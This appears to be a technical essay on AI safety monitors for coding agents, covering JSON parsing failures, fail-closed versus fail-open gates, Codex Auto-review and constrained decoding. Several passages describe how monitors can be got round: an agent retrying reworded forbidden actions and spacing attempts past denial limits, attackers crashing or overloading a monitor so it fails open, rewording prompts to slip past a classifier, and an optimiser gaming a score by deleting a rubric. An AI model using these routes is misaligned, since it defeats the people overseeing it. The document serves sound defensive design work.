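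Failure rates range from almost zero to more than half, depending on the model, the prompt and the parser. In *SciIntBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each judged 21,600 replies to prompts that tested research integrity. GPT-5.5 failed to return a valid judgement for 108 replies (0.50%) and Claude Opus 4.7 for 979 (4.53%).

The closest evidence for monitors comes from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026). The researchers gave model judges a safety policy and records of agents' behaviour, and asked for a safe or unsafe verdict in JSON. Three of the four main judges always returned a verdict that the parser could read. The fourth, Gemini-3-Flash, returned malformed JSON on 55 of 300 items, even with a tolerant parser and up to two retries.

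These failures complicated the main experiment, which measured how often a verdict changed when the researchers reworded the policy without altering its meaning. After excluding the 55 items, they had 735 comparisons for Gemini-3-Flash, but 153 lacked a readable verdict on the reworded policy. Weng and colleagues therefore gave two figures. Rewording changed 7.6% of verdicts among the readable pairs, beyond the variation between identical runs, and the figure rose to 26.6% when they counted every unreadable verdict as a change. Evaluators of monitors can also report two results, counting unreadable verdicts first as correct and then as missed. If the results differ widely, the failures are too common to ignore.

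Weng and colleagues did not use constrained decoding, partly because providers support it unevenly. Gemini-3-Flash accepted the JSON mode setting but returned ordinary prose without reporting an error. A developer relying on that setting would have needed post-hoc validation to discover the failure.

Parsing failures can also vary with language. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to judge code comments in Dutch, English, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Across all models and prompts, failures were slightly more common outside English. Most models had low failure rates, but gpt-oss-20b failed to return parseable output on more than 20% of prompts. The causes included malformed JSON, endless repetition that led to truncation, and refusals.

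Katzy and colleagues also found replies that parsed correctly but contained no information. When they asked Qwen3-VL-235B to reason step by step, it returned empty JSON fields in more than 60% of its Polish replies and more than 80% of its Dutch ones. The problem disappeared with other prompts. The running schema would reject an empty decision, because an empty string is not an allowed value, but it would accept an empty rationale. A validator can require the rationale to contain text. A developer who plans to use a monitor in several languages needs to test it in each one.

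### Why the same input tends to fail again

Re-asking looks very effective if each try is independent. Let q be the chance that one try produces no usable verdict, and let k be the total number of tries:

```
P(no usable verdict after k tries) = q^k
```

With a failure rate of 5%, three tries would leave only 0.0125% of actions without a verdict, or one in 8,000. But the formula assumes that every input is equally likely to fail and that one failure tells us nothing about the next. If each input x has its own failure rate, q(x), the correct figure is an average:

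```
P(no usable verdict after k tries) = average of q(x)^k over all inputs
```

This average is never smaller than the first formula's result, and it can be much larger. Suppose that 4% of inputs always fail and the other 96% fail 1% of the time. About 5% of first tries then fail. Retrying resolves nearly all of the chance failures but none of the consistent ones, so after three tries 4% of all actions still have no verdict, over 300 times as many as the first formula predicts.

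Several causes of invalid output persist across retries. A long command may use up the output limit each time, and disturbing content may trigger a refusal each time. Many developers also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero, so a repeated request tends to produce nearly the same reply. Adding the parser's error message to the prompt may fix a missing quotation mark, but it is unlikely to reverse a refusal.

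*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats repeated calls as independent only as an approximation. Shared server conditions can also make failures occur together, so estimates that assume independence may be too optimistic. About 21% of Gemini-3-Flash's comparisons lacked a readable verdict after up to three tries. If the tries had been independent and equally likely to fail, each would have had to fail about 59% of the time. It is more plausible that some prompts failed repeatedly.

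Failures can also cluster under particular prompt wordings. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, the strict parser rejected 188 of 306 replies to a neutral version of the judging criterion, but only 23 of 306 to a strict version. The temperature was fixed at zero, so resending the neutral version would probably have produced the same code fences. Changing the prompt or removing the fences in code would help more than repeating the request.

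The most important safety question is whether failures cluster on harmful inputs. Suppose a monitor reviews 10,000 actions, of which 100 are forbidden, and returns no usable verdict for 50. If the failures fall at random, they will typically affect at most one forbidden action. If 20 of the 50 are refusals on forbidden actions, a fifth of the forbidden actions will have no verdict, although the overall failure rate is still 0.5%.

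The evidence for such clustering is indirect. Katzy and colleagues found that refusals caused some parse failures even when models were judging code comments, which are rarely harmful. The figures in *SciIntBench* imply that both judges failed on the same 35 replies, whereas unrelated failures would have overlapped on only about five. Some replies were therefore harder to judge, but not necessarily because they were harmful. In a sample of 1,000 replies, three were failed generations with nothing to judge. At that rate, there would be about 65 among the 21,600 replies, which would be enough to explain the whole overlap.

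Failures also occur on clear cases. When Weng and colleagues looked only at items on which strict and lenient human labels agreed, counting Gemini-3-Flash's unreadable verdicts as changes raised the result from 6.5% to 21.5%. To settle the question for a particular monitor, its developer would need to compare failure rates on harmful and harmless actions with the same prompt and parser.

### A parser default that improved the score

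An incident Wahi reported shows how a parser can hide a complete failure of the judge. In an early prototype, a judge model rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness, and the system compared its ratings with those of human experts. At first the ratings were wrong by 0.96 points on average. A second model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and the system kept whichever version reduced the error.

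The optimiser then replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, "[...Core Rubrics...]". Without the guide, the judge wrote prose with none of the expected rating fields. The parser raised errors, but the surrounding code caught them and silently substituted a rating of 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best it had found.

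The error fell because 3 is a good guess when most human ratings lie near the middle of the scale. If experts rate three codebases 2, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 4, 4 and 5, the judge is wrong by 1.33 points on average. A constant rating of 3 is wrong by only 0.67, although it contains no information about the codebases.

Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the broken prompt, but also counts the incident among the 13 changes that automatic safeguards stopped. Either way, the original selection process promoted the prompt. Each component had worked as its developers intended, and the fault was in an error handler that nobody had considered part of the measurement.

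The same default would be even harder to notice in a monitor, because most actions are harmless. In the Codex snapshot described earlier, the monitor denied seven of the 720 requests it reviewed. A parser that replaced every verdict with "allow" would match 713 of those decisions, or 99%, while approving all seven requests the monitor had denied. A developer who tracked only overall agreement might conclude that the system was working well.

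Wahi found another permissive default in the data used to check the systems' answers. Software that converted human reviews of contracts into labels marked a clause as compliant if it didn't find a particular piece of text, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. As a result, a model's correct warnings about missing tax clauses counted as errors, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt to improve the score.

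Strict code caused the opposite problem in another of Wahi's systems. A new prompt specified a list of findings instead of a single JSON object, and the model returned a valid list with correct classifications. The scoring script accepted only an object, so it crashed. Depending on how the surrounding software handled the crash, the run either stopped or scored zero, and a zero made the system discard a good prompt. This wasted useful work, but it did not lead the system to accept a broken judge as an improvement.

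A parser can avoid both problems by returning a separate result, such as "unusable", that neither the gate nor the scoring code can treat as a decision. Developers can count these results and investigate a sudden rise. Berriche and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish their rates of invalid responses for a similar reason. In one test they audited, Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were correct, and because the scoring code ignored the other 998, it reported an accuracy of 100%.

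## The case for failing closed

When a parser reports an unusable verdict, the gate still has to run the action or block it. Supporters of failing closed argue that the choice of default matters more than how the monitor produces its JSON. Constrained decoding and careful parsing make unusable verdicts rarer, but timeouts, refusals and outages still happen. A faulty monitor delays its users if the gate blocks the action each time, but if the gate runs the action, the monitor gives no protection and possibly nobody notices.

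### Permission instead of exclusion

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of fail-safe defaults for shared computers, under which nobody has access until a rule grants it. They argue that a bug in a system that grants permission tends to shut out a legitimate user, who complains, while a bug in a system that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, and normal use may never reveal it. In a monitor, the second kind of bug lets policy violations through unnoticed.

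MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of software weaknesses, includes failing open as CWE-636, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')". OWASP, a non-profit that ranks the main risks to web applications, added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", a category that includes failing open, to its Top 10 in 2025.

In code, the difference can come down to a single comparison, and a capitalised "Deny" is only one of the answers it affects:

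```
decision = ask_monitor(command)    # empty if anything goes wrong

# Gate A: block if the verdict is "deny"
if decision == "deny":
    block(command)
else:
    run(command)

# Gate B: run only if the verdict is "allow"
if decision == "allow":
    run(command)
else:
    block(command)
```

| Monitor's answer | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| "allow" | Runs | Runs |
| "deny" | Blocks | Blocks |
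| "escalate" | Runs | Blocks |
| "Deny" | Runs | Blocks |
| Nothing, after a timeout or refusal | Runs | Blocks |

The gates give the same result for "allow" and "deny", the answers a developer is most likely to test, so the fault in Gate A can stay hidden for a long time. "Escalate" is the most awkward case because it satisfies the schema and raises no error, yet Gate A deletes the branch when a person should have reviewed the command.

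A complete version of Gate B also validates the verdict and handles errors:

```
approved = false
try:
    reply    = ask_monitor(command, time_limit)
    verdict  = validate(parse(reply), schema)
    approved = (verdict.decision == "allow")
except any error:
    record the failure

if approved:
    run(command)
else:
    block(command)
```

The variable `approved` starts as false, and only a valid "allow" can change it. A missing quotation mark, a timeout or a bug in the validator leaves it false.

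OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers building their own agents, contains both patterns. Its sample code uses a model to check whether a user wants help with mathematics homework, and blocks the request only if the model's answer equals true. If the model returns no answer, the comparison is false and the request goes through. That hardly matters for homework, but a developer who copied the pattern to check shell commands would have built Gate A. Later in the guide, OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to "fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable".

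The gate's position also matters, because some agents run every action unless a separate program blocks it. If that program crashes, the gate fails open and the action runs, so an attacker can succeed by breaking the monitor without having to fool it. *fix(pi): fail closed on oversized post-tool hook errors* (internet-dot, June 2026) corrected such a fault in Guard, a security tool for coding agents. Guard had allowed the action when its check crashed or timed out. The fix also shortened large tool outputs before the check, so that an oversized output could no longer bypass it. An attacker who controls what a tool returns, such as the contents of a web page, might have exploited that gap.

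A fail-closed default cannot block an action that the monitor never checks. According to OpenAI's guide, the company's input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and its output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. A command that another agent issues in between would skip both, so OpenAI recommends placing the check next to the tool that carries out the action.

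### How Codex handles a failed review

Auto-review, the monitor in OpenAI's Codex, is a fail-closed gate in a widely used product. OpenAI first called it Guardian, and an early version appears in the public Codex repository in pull request 13692 (a proposed code change), *Add guardian approval MVP*. The reviewer has 90 seconds to return a JSON object with a risk level, a risk score from 0 to 100, a rationale and a list of evidence. The object has no decision field, so the gate uses the score and approves the action if it is below 80.

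If the reviewer times out, fails to start or returns malformed output, the code creates its own assessment with a risk score of 100. The usual comparison then always blocks the action. Wahi's prototype also made up a result when its judge failed, but it used a rating of 3, which made a broken judge look acceptable.

A smaller drawback of the invented score was that the function returned "denied" for both timeouts and dangerous commands, and the two results differed only in the warning text. According to *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (2026), a blog post about the reviewer's faults, some operators adjusted their policies when the real problem was a slow connection. OpenAI began showing timeouts separately in April 2026.

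The early version also used constrained decoding and post-hoc validation. The code supplied a JSON schema to constrain the reviewer's final message, described the same format in the prompt, and parsed the reply. The schema is useful even with a strict default. If 1% of the 720 verdicts in OpenAI's snapshot had been malformed, the gate would have blocked about seven requests on top of the seven denials, doubling the number of interruptions.

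Other parts of the code protect the reviewer. It runs in a read-only sandbox and cannot request further permissions. It also ignores the user's rules for commands, since a loose rule could silently allow a command the reviewer tried to run. The code uses GPT-5.4 as the reviewer if the provider offers it, and the main agent's model otherwise. Without this fallback, a missing model would block every request.

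A fail-closed rule applies only to what the code treats as a failure. To limit the size of the prompt, the early version shortened long strings in the proposed action to about 1,000 tokens and inserted a marker where text was missing. The reviewer might therefore receive only part of a very long command. If it returned a low score, the gate would run the whole command, because the review had technically succeeded. A stricter gate would treat a shortened command as unreviewed.

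### What Auto-review covers, and when it gives up

OpenAI's pull request 13860, *Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI* (charley-oai, 2026), soon extended the reviewer's work to requests from subagents and from tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to other software. It also separated the setting for when an action needs approval from the setting for who reviews it.

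Auto-review now covers several kinds of request, according to OpenAI:

- shell commands that need more permissions than the sandbox gives
- network requests that the sandbox blocks
- file edits outside the permitted folders
- calls to connected tools that require approval
- browser visits to a new website

Requests to control desktop applications still go to the user. If the user has switched approvals off, the reviewer has nothing to review. The reviewer's policy aims to stop the agent from sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security broadly or persistently, and causing damage that is hard to reverse, such as deleting a shared branch.

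In OpenAI's use, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. Of the seven denied requests in the snapshot, the agent found a safer alternative for four and asked the user a question about the other three. A block is therefore less disruptive to an agent than to an ordinary program, which would stop.

Codex also interrupts the turn (the agent's work on one user request) after three consecutive denials or ten denials in the last 50 reviews. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026) reports these limits from documentation that OpenAI published on 11 May 2026. Any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, so the ten-denial limit is needed to interrupt an agent that mixes forbidden requests with harmless ones.

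An agent can improve its chance of getting a forbidden action approved by repeatedly proposing versions of it. The reviewer caught 90.3% of cases in OpenAI's synthetic tests of overeager behaviour. If it catches each version independently at that rate, the chance that at least one of three attempts will succeed is about 26% (1 − 0.903³). If the agent puts a harmless request after every denial, it can make ten attempts before Codex interrupts it, and the chance rises to about 64%. Real attempts would be less independent, because a reviewer that recognises one version will often recognise the next. But an agent could avoid both limits by spacing its attempts far enough apart.

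The limits should rarely interrupt legitimate work by chance. If the reviewer wrongly denied 0.9% of harmless requests at random, it would deny three in a row less than one time in a million. An interruption is more likely to occur because the agent keeps trying a forbidden action or the reviewer keeps misjudging the same harmless one.

Codex keeps up to ten recent denials in each conversation, and the user can approve one of them for a single retry of exactly the same action. The retry goes back to the reviewer along with the user's approval, but the reviewer can still deny it if the policy does not let users override that type of denial.

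### How well the reviewer judges

Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users at OpenAI had approved in March 2026. Rejecting the other 0.9% was not necessarily a mistake, since users sometimes approve commands they do not understand. Including actions that stayed inside the sandbox, 99.93% of all actions went ahead.

To find out whether a reviewer is useful, developers need to know how many forbidden actions it catches. Its approval rate doesn't show this. If only one request in 200 is forbidden, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.5%. That reviewer and OpenAI's own would both fail the test in *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong*, which advises that a reviewer with an approval rate above 99% adds delay without value.

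On that measure, the reviewer's results depend on the threat. It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page to take over the agent. These cases involved running the attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%, close to the 90.3% for overeager behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the additional misses to cases that were not serious enough to block, and say their researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

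All these misses are valid approvals, so a fail-closed default would not stop them. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands that the user had not authorised. OpenAI warns that Auto-review is not a security guarantee and does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could describe a harmful request so that it looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

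The product is still changing. Codex 0.170.0, released on 18 November 2026, reserved part of the reviewer's context for the results of certain commands, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

### The argument for failing open

Some products run the action by default when a check cannot run. OpenAI's Guardrails, a library of safety checks for applications, has two modes for handling such errors. As of February 2026, its *Quickstart* listed "Fail-Safe Mode" as the default. In this mode, if a check cannot run, the library reports that the check found no problem, and the application continues. OpenAI's example of such an error is an invalid model name, so one misspelling could disable a check on every request. In "Fail-Secure Mode", which the developer has to switch on, the library raises an error instead.

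The term "fail-safe" is confusing because OpenAI uses it for failing open, while Saltzer and Schroeder used it for denying access by default. Makers of electric locks use it as OpenAI does. A fail-safe lock opens when the power fails, so that people can escape a fire, and a fail-secure lock stays shut. The safer choice depends on whether trapping people inside is a greater danger than letting intruders in.

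Microsoft made a similar choice for the content filter on its Azure OpenAI service. As of November 2025, if the filter was down or too slow, the request still completed without filtering. The response carried the normal success code, 200, along with an error object that read "The contents are not filtered". A developer can look for this object and treat the response as unusable, which makes the application fail closed even though the service fails open. An application that checks only the status code would miss the error.

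The main argument for failing open is availability. Most actions are harmless, so during an outage a strict gate mainly stops legitimate work. Let p be the probability that a waiting action is one the monitor would have denied, H the cost of running such an action, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. On average, failing closed is cheaper if:

```
p × H > (1 − p) × B
```

In the Codex snapshot, p was 7/720, or about 1%. Failing closed was worthwhile if a forbidden action did more than about 102 times as much damage as an unnecessary block. If a block wastes one minute, the forbidden action has to destroy at least an hour and 42 minutes of work. Deleting a shared branch could easily do that. An offensive sentence in a chatbot's reply might not do that much damage, which makes Microsoft's default easier to defend. However, its filter also covers violence and self-harm.

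The calculation assumes that failures occur at random. If monitors refuse more often on harmful material, or attackers cause some of the failures, p will be higher among actions without a verdict. If p is 10%, failing closed is justified once allowing a forbidden action does nine times as much harm as blocking a permitted one.

A developer can also make outages less disruptive by sending fewer actions to the reviewer. Actions inside the sandbox, which were the great majority in the snapshot, could have continued without it. OpenAI advises users who see too many reviews to widen the sandbox in precise ways, for example by permitting edits in one extra folder or a specific test command. Permitting every command that begins with `python` would also reduce reviews, but such a command can do almost anything.

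### The costs of blocking

Failing closed can stop legitimate work when a technical error prevents a verdict. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026) describes an early fault in Codex, in which an error in Microsoft's Azure service caused a review to finish without a verdict and Codex denied the action. OpenAI fixed the underlying error and kept the fail-closed rule. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* lists other possible causes of missing verdicts, including long sessions that fill the reviewer's context and replies that reach their length limit. Long autonomous sessions, where a monitor is most useful, may therefore have more unnecessary blocks.

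Attackers can also trigger blocks deliberately. A file or web page might contain material that makes the monitor refuse to answer, or instructions so suspicious that it denies the next few requests. In Codex, three consecutive denials would end the turn. The attacker could not run a forbidden command this way, but could stop the agent from working. That would be a serious weakness in an agent that responds to break-ins, because an intruder could disable it by triggering blocks.

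Failing closed may do the most damage by leading users to switch the check off. Trębacz and colleagues describe three ways that frequent approval requests made Codex less safe before Auto-review. Some users moved to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox and the approvals. Others wrote very broad rules, and a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command that began with `python`. Still others approved commands without understanding them. These problems arose with human approval, but a monitor that blocked too much would give users the same reasons to avoid it.

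OpenAI drew a similar lesson from a model that reviews code, arguing that defences often fail because they are impractical. To make the model usable, OpenAI prioritised precision (the share of alarms that are correct) over recall (the share of real problems caught). To illustrate the trade-off for a monitor, suppose it catches 95% of forbidden actions but a fifth of users switch it off. If all users face the same risks, it catches 76% of forbidden actions overall, fewer than a monitor that catches 85% and stays on for everyone.

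In July 2026, an update to Auto-review appears to have blocked too much. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a blog post, reports that version 0.144.0 of Codex, released on 9 July, gave the reviewer a new prompt, and that the reviewer then misclassified ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. Four days later, OpenAI restored the earlier policy in version 0.144.2. The release note, quoted in the post, describes the change as "rolling back a prompting regression" but does not mention false blocks, so the reason for the rollback is less certain than the rollback itself.

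If the blog post is right, the reviewer was returning valid but mistaken denials, so failing open on errors would not have helped. Developers can reduce the risk of mistaken denials by testing each new prompt before release on a large set of harmless actions, including routine ones such as uploading code.

The same post suggests that users replace words such as "exfiltration" in their prompts to avoid a separate OpenAI classifier that looks for cybersecurity risks. That advice may help honest developers, but it also teaches people to hide relevant information from a safety check.

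### What to do when no verdict arrives

A gate can fail closed without ending the task. Four fallbacks are common, and each would treat the branch deletion differently during an outage.

| Fallback | What happens to the deletion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The branch stays, and the agent tries something else or stops | Legitimate work stops too |
| Ask a person | The user reads the command and decides | Delay and careless approval |
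| Use a second monitor | Another model returns a verdict | It may share the fault or be easier to fool |
| Allow only reversible actions | Code blocks the deletion but lets the agent create a local branch | Code has to recognise reversible actions |

**Denial** is the simplest fallback and depends on no other service. It is most tolerable when the agent receives the reason for the block, because it can reasonably retry the same command later after a timeout but should not retry it after a real denial.

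**Asking a person** works best when requests are rare. In the snapshot, three of 10,000 actions led to a question for the user. If the reviewer had been down and every request had gone to the user instead, there would have been 720 questions. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* warns that people used to automatic approval may assume the monitor would have caught anything dangerous. The post offers no measurements, but Claude Code users' 93% acceptance rate makes the concern plausible. The request should therefore make clear that no monitor has checked the command. The person doesn't have to be present when the request arrives, because OpenAI's software for building agents can save a paused run and resume it after the decision.

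**A second monitor** keeps work moving without a person, provided that it runs on a different provider's servers, so that one outage doesn't stop both. If a disturbing file makes one model refuse, a similar model may refuse as well. A weaker second monitor is a greater danger, because an attacker who can make the main monitor fail can then send actions to the one that is easier to fool. The gate should consult the second monitor only when the first returns no usable verdict, since asking again after a denial gives a forbidden action another chance to be approved.

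**Allowing only reversible actions** limits the damage from a mistake. But when the monitor's verdict is missing, its risk rating is missing too, so ordinary code has to determine which actions are reversible. This is not always clear from the command. Sending a file to an outside server deletes nothing but cannot be undone, and `python cleanup.py` does not show what the script will do. The code therefore needs to permit a short list of actions and block everything else, because a list of forbidden commands would allow any destructive command its developer forgot.

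Developers can combine these fallbacks. During an outage, the gate could let the agent create local branches but send the deletion to the user for approval, and block it if the user does not answer by a deadline.

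## Does constraining the output make the judgement worse?

Published tests disagree about whether constraining the output helps or hurts. On a set of school maths problems, a mask raised one model's score from 0% to 86.7%. On a calendar task, a mask cut another model's rate of correct requests from 91.5% to 48.0%, although every request was valid JSON. A loss like that would be dangerous in a monitor, because the gate would act on the wrong verdicts and report no error. Most of the disagreement comes from how researchers score malformed answers and where the model does its reasoning, with the mask itself usually accounting for less.

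In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that language models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a set format. dottxt, which develops Outlines and so has an interest in the question, replied that the prompts for free and structured answers were not comparable. With better-matched prompts, it found structured answers as good as free ones or better. Castillo checked that reply in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* and found that it held for Llama-3-8B but only partly for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini scored about the same either way on maths problems and a letter puzzle, but its free answers were clearly better when it had to track objects that people were swapping.

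### The cost of the request and the cost of the mask

An instruction to answer in JSON can change a model's answer even if no mask is active. Lee and colleagues measured the effects of the instruction and the mask separately. They gave ten models competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and some writing tasks, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX as formats. They compared free answers with answers to a prompt that requested the format, then kept that prompt and added a mask. Any loss in the first comparison is due to the instruction, and any further loss is due to the mask.

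In the six openly available models, requesting the format lowered scores by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and applying the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, reasoning task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the request alone was enough to produce it.

Those averages cover all four formats, but monitors mostly write JSON. The JSON results, averaged over the same six models and several versions of the prompt, show somewhat larger losses:

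| Task | JSON requested, no mask | JSON requested, with mask | Added by the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, multiple choice | −6.9 points | −7.3 points | 0.4 |
| Logic puzzles, multiple choice | −1.8 | −3.4 | 1.6 |
| Maths, open answers | −6.6 | −10.9 | 4.3 |
| Average | −5.1 | −7.2 | 2.1 |

The mask hurt performance most on the maths questions, where the model had to work out an open-ended answer, and very little on the science questions, where it chose from four options. A monitor also chooses from a short list, so the science result is probably the better guide to how the mask would affect it.

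Lee and colleagues trace much of the loss to shorter reasoning. When they requested a format, 71% of the answers were shorter than the free answers to the same questions. Models were most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one where the format changed the length most, and the pattern was nearly the same with and without the mask. Replacing constrained decoding with post-hoc validation therefore doesn't avoid the loss that comes from asking for JSON. To avoid it, a developer has to let the monitor reason or answer in prose first.

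Newer hosted models mostly avoided the loss. When asked for a format without a mask, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points on average, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained 2.5 each, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2. With a mask for JSON, the three newer models did better than with free-form answers in eight of nine comparisons. All four are among their makers' cheaper models, so the results do not directly cover the most capable ones.

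GPT-5.4-nano's maths score fell by 59.4 points when Lee and colleagues used a mask to enforce XML instead of JSON. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. GPT-5-nano did not have this problem with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model on structured output mainly in JSON. A developer who wants a monitor to use an unusual format would need to test the monitor in that format.

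Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, also found that requesting a structured format had little effect on a large hosted model. They asked GPT-4o for JSON, XML or YAML on eight reasoning tasks, mostly without enforcing the format. They report no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios, which are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two levels of statistical significance. At the usual 5% level, the format had a significant effect in two of the 24, and about one would be expected by chance. In one of the two, YAML improved the score from 94.0% to 97.7%. Some of the tests were too small to rule out a real effect. On 40 questions about computer networks, for example, accuracy rose from 25% to 33% with JSON, but the difference was not significant.

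Verma (2026) argues instead that the mask does more harm than the request, in a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models* titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". Differences between models and software could explain part of the disagreement. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the effect of JSON with a mask ranged from a loss of 22.8 points (SmolLM3 on maths) to a gain of 6.5 (Nemotron 3 Nano on logic puzzles). Verma also cites a study by Pape and colleagues in which one model's accuracy on school maths varied by 16.6 points across five programs for running it. Testing the monitor itself is therefore more reliable than using an average from other people's tests.

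### How scoring can turn a loss into a gain

Nguyen and colleagues found that masks consistently helped. They tested ten openly available models on maths and letter puzzles, with and without a mask, using the same prompt and required format. They counted answers that did not parse as wrong, which explains the 0% score at the start of this section. Almost none of Gemma2-9B's JSON replies parsed without a mask, yet the model got 82.9% of the same problems right when it reasoned in ordinary text and wrote only the answer in JSON.

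Their figures can be used to check how much of the gain came from formatting. The table shows each model's accuracy on readable replies alone, calculated by dividing its score without a mask by the share of its replies that parsed.

| Model, school maths in JSON | Replies that parsed, no mask | Correct, no mask | Correct among those that parsed | Correct with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.5% | 17.6% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
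| Llama3-8B | 58.7% | 42.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 56.7% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 82.2% | 61.0% | 74.2% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 85.3% | 88.2% | 88.3% |

For four of these five models, the last two columns nearly match. The mask made more of their answers readable, but they were about as good at maths as before. Qwen3.5-2B is the exception, partly because 11.6% of its replies failed to parse even though the mask enforced the format.

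A mask that enforces only the format changes nothing when the model already follows that format. On the puzzle about the last letters of four names, Qwen3-8B scored 75.6% with and without the mask, and Qwen3.5-4B scored 83.8% both times. Nguyen and colleagues ran these tests at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, so their theorem predicts this result.

Lee and colleagues used the opposite scoring rule. To measure reasoning alone, they gave credit for a correct answer even if the format was invalid. Under that rule, the mask lowered the open models' accuracy from 57.3% to 55.7%, but it raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%. If correct answers were equally common among valid and invalid replies, the share of replies that were both valid and correct would have risen from about 32% to 51%. The same experiment can therefore show a loss of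 1.6 points or a gain of about 19, depending on whether correct answers in broken JSON get credit.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) reports both kinds of score for three small models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Ray tested them on simple synthetic problems, such as two-step arithmetic and logic. In one run the prompt asked for JSON, and in the other a mask enforced an object with a single answer field.

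| Measure | JSON requested in the prompt | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Output fits the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer is correct, whatever its format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Answer is correct and software can use it | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Output fits the schema but the answer is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The 8.7-point loss in the second row nearly disappears in the third because many of the correct answers were in a form that software could not use. In arithmetic, correct answers fell from 32.2% to 5.3%, but usable correct answers rose from 3.3% to 5.3%.

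The last row is the most worrying for a fail-closed gate. Without the mask, more than a third of the outputs were invalid, and a gate would have blocked the action each time. With the mask, almost all of those failures became valid but wrong answers. In a monitor, some of these would be needless denials, but others would be wrong approvals. A developer who counted only usable correct answers would see almost no change and could miss a large increase in wrong verdicts that the gate accepts.

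Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found gains in models of a similar size. Chavan tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as copying details from a receipt into JSON. A mask raised the accuracy of the contents from 77.1% to 98.6% for Llama-3.2-1B and left Qwen3-4B at 100%. One common error was a price written as text, "4.98", where the schema required a number. The model had read the price correctly, so the mask only had to change its type. With 14 tasks, one task can change a model's score by seven points. Still, the contrast with Ray makes sense, because masks help much more when the main difficulty is the format than when the model doesn't know the answer.

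Verma demonstrated the effect of scoring even more simply, by using three different rules to extract the final numbers from the same saved set of Qwen3-8B's answers to maths problems. Measured accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4% depending on the rule. Lee and colleagues had the same problem. Their first scoring program missed correct maths answers in unfamiliar notation, and replacing it with a model judge reduced the apparent loss from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

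Scoring can favour masked models in tests of verdicts too. *ClaimDB* (2026) asks models to label a claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough information. It notes that a masked model always produces one of the three labels, so it gets about a third right by guessing, while unmasked models can lose points for formatting alone. Such guesses should not count in a monitor's favour, since a fail-closed gate would have blocked the action if the verdict had been unreadable.

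### The calendar test

Scoring cannot explain Ray's most striking result, because every output was valid both with and without a mask. Ray gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 requests to schedule a meeting. The model had to return a JSON object with the name of a calendar tool and the meeting's title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. It returned 183 correct objects when the prompt alone asked for this format, but 96 with a mask.

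Of the 104 failures under the mask, 102 had the wrong duration and no other error. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model wrote 180. The schema accepted any whole number from 1 upwards, so a calendar program would have booked a three-hour meeting without reporting an error.

The result is hard to reconcile with the theorem described earlier. If the prompt stays the same and the mask permits the correct answers that the model writes without it, masking cannot make those answers less likely. Given the drop of 43.5 points, at least one of these conditions probably failed. The mask may have imposed a field order, spacing or tokenization that the model would not normally use. The prompts may also have differed. The template that Ray prints does not name the required fields, yet the model got every field name right in all 200 unconstrained answers, so its full prompt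 probably contained more.

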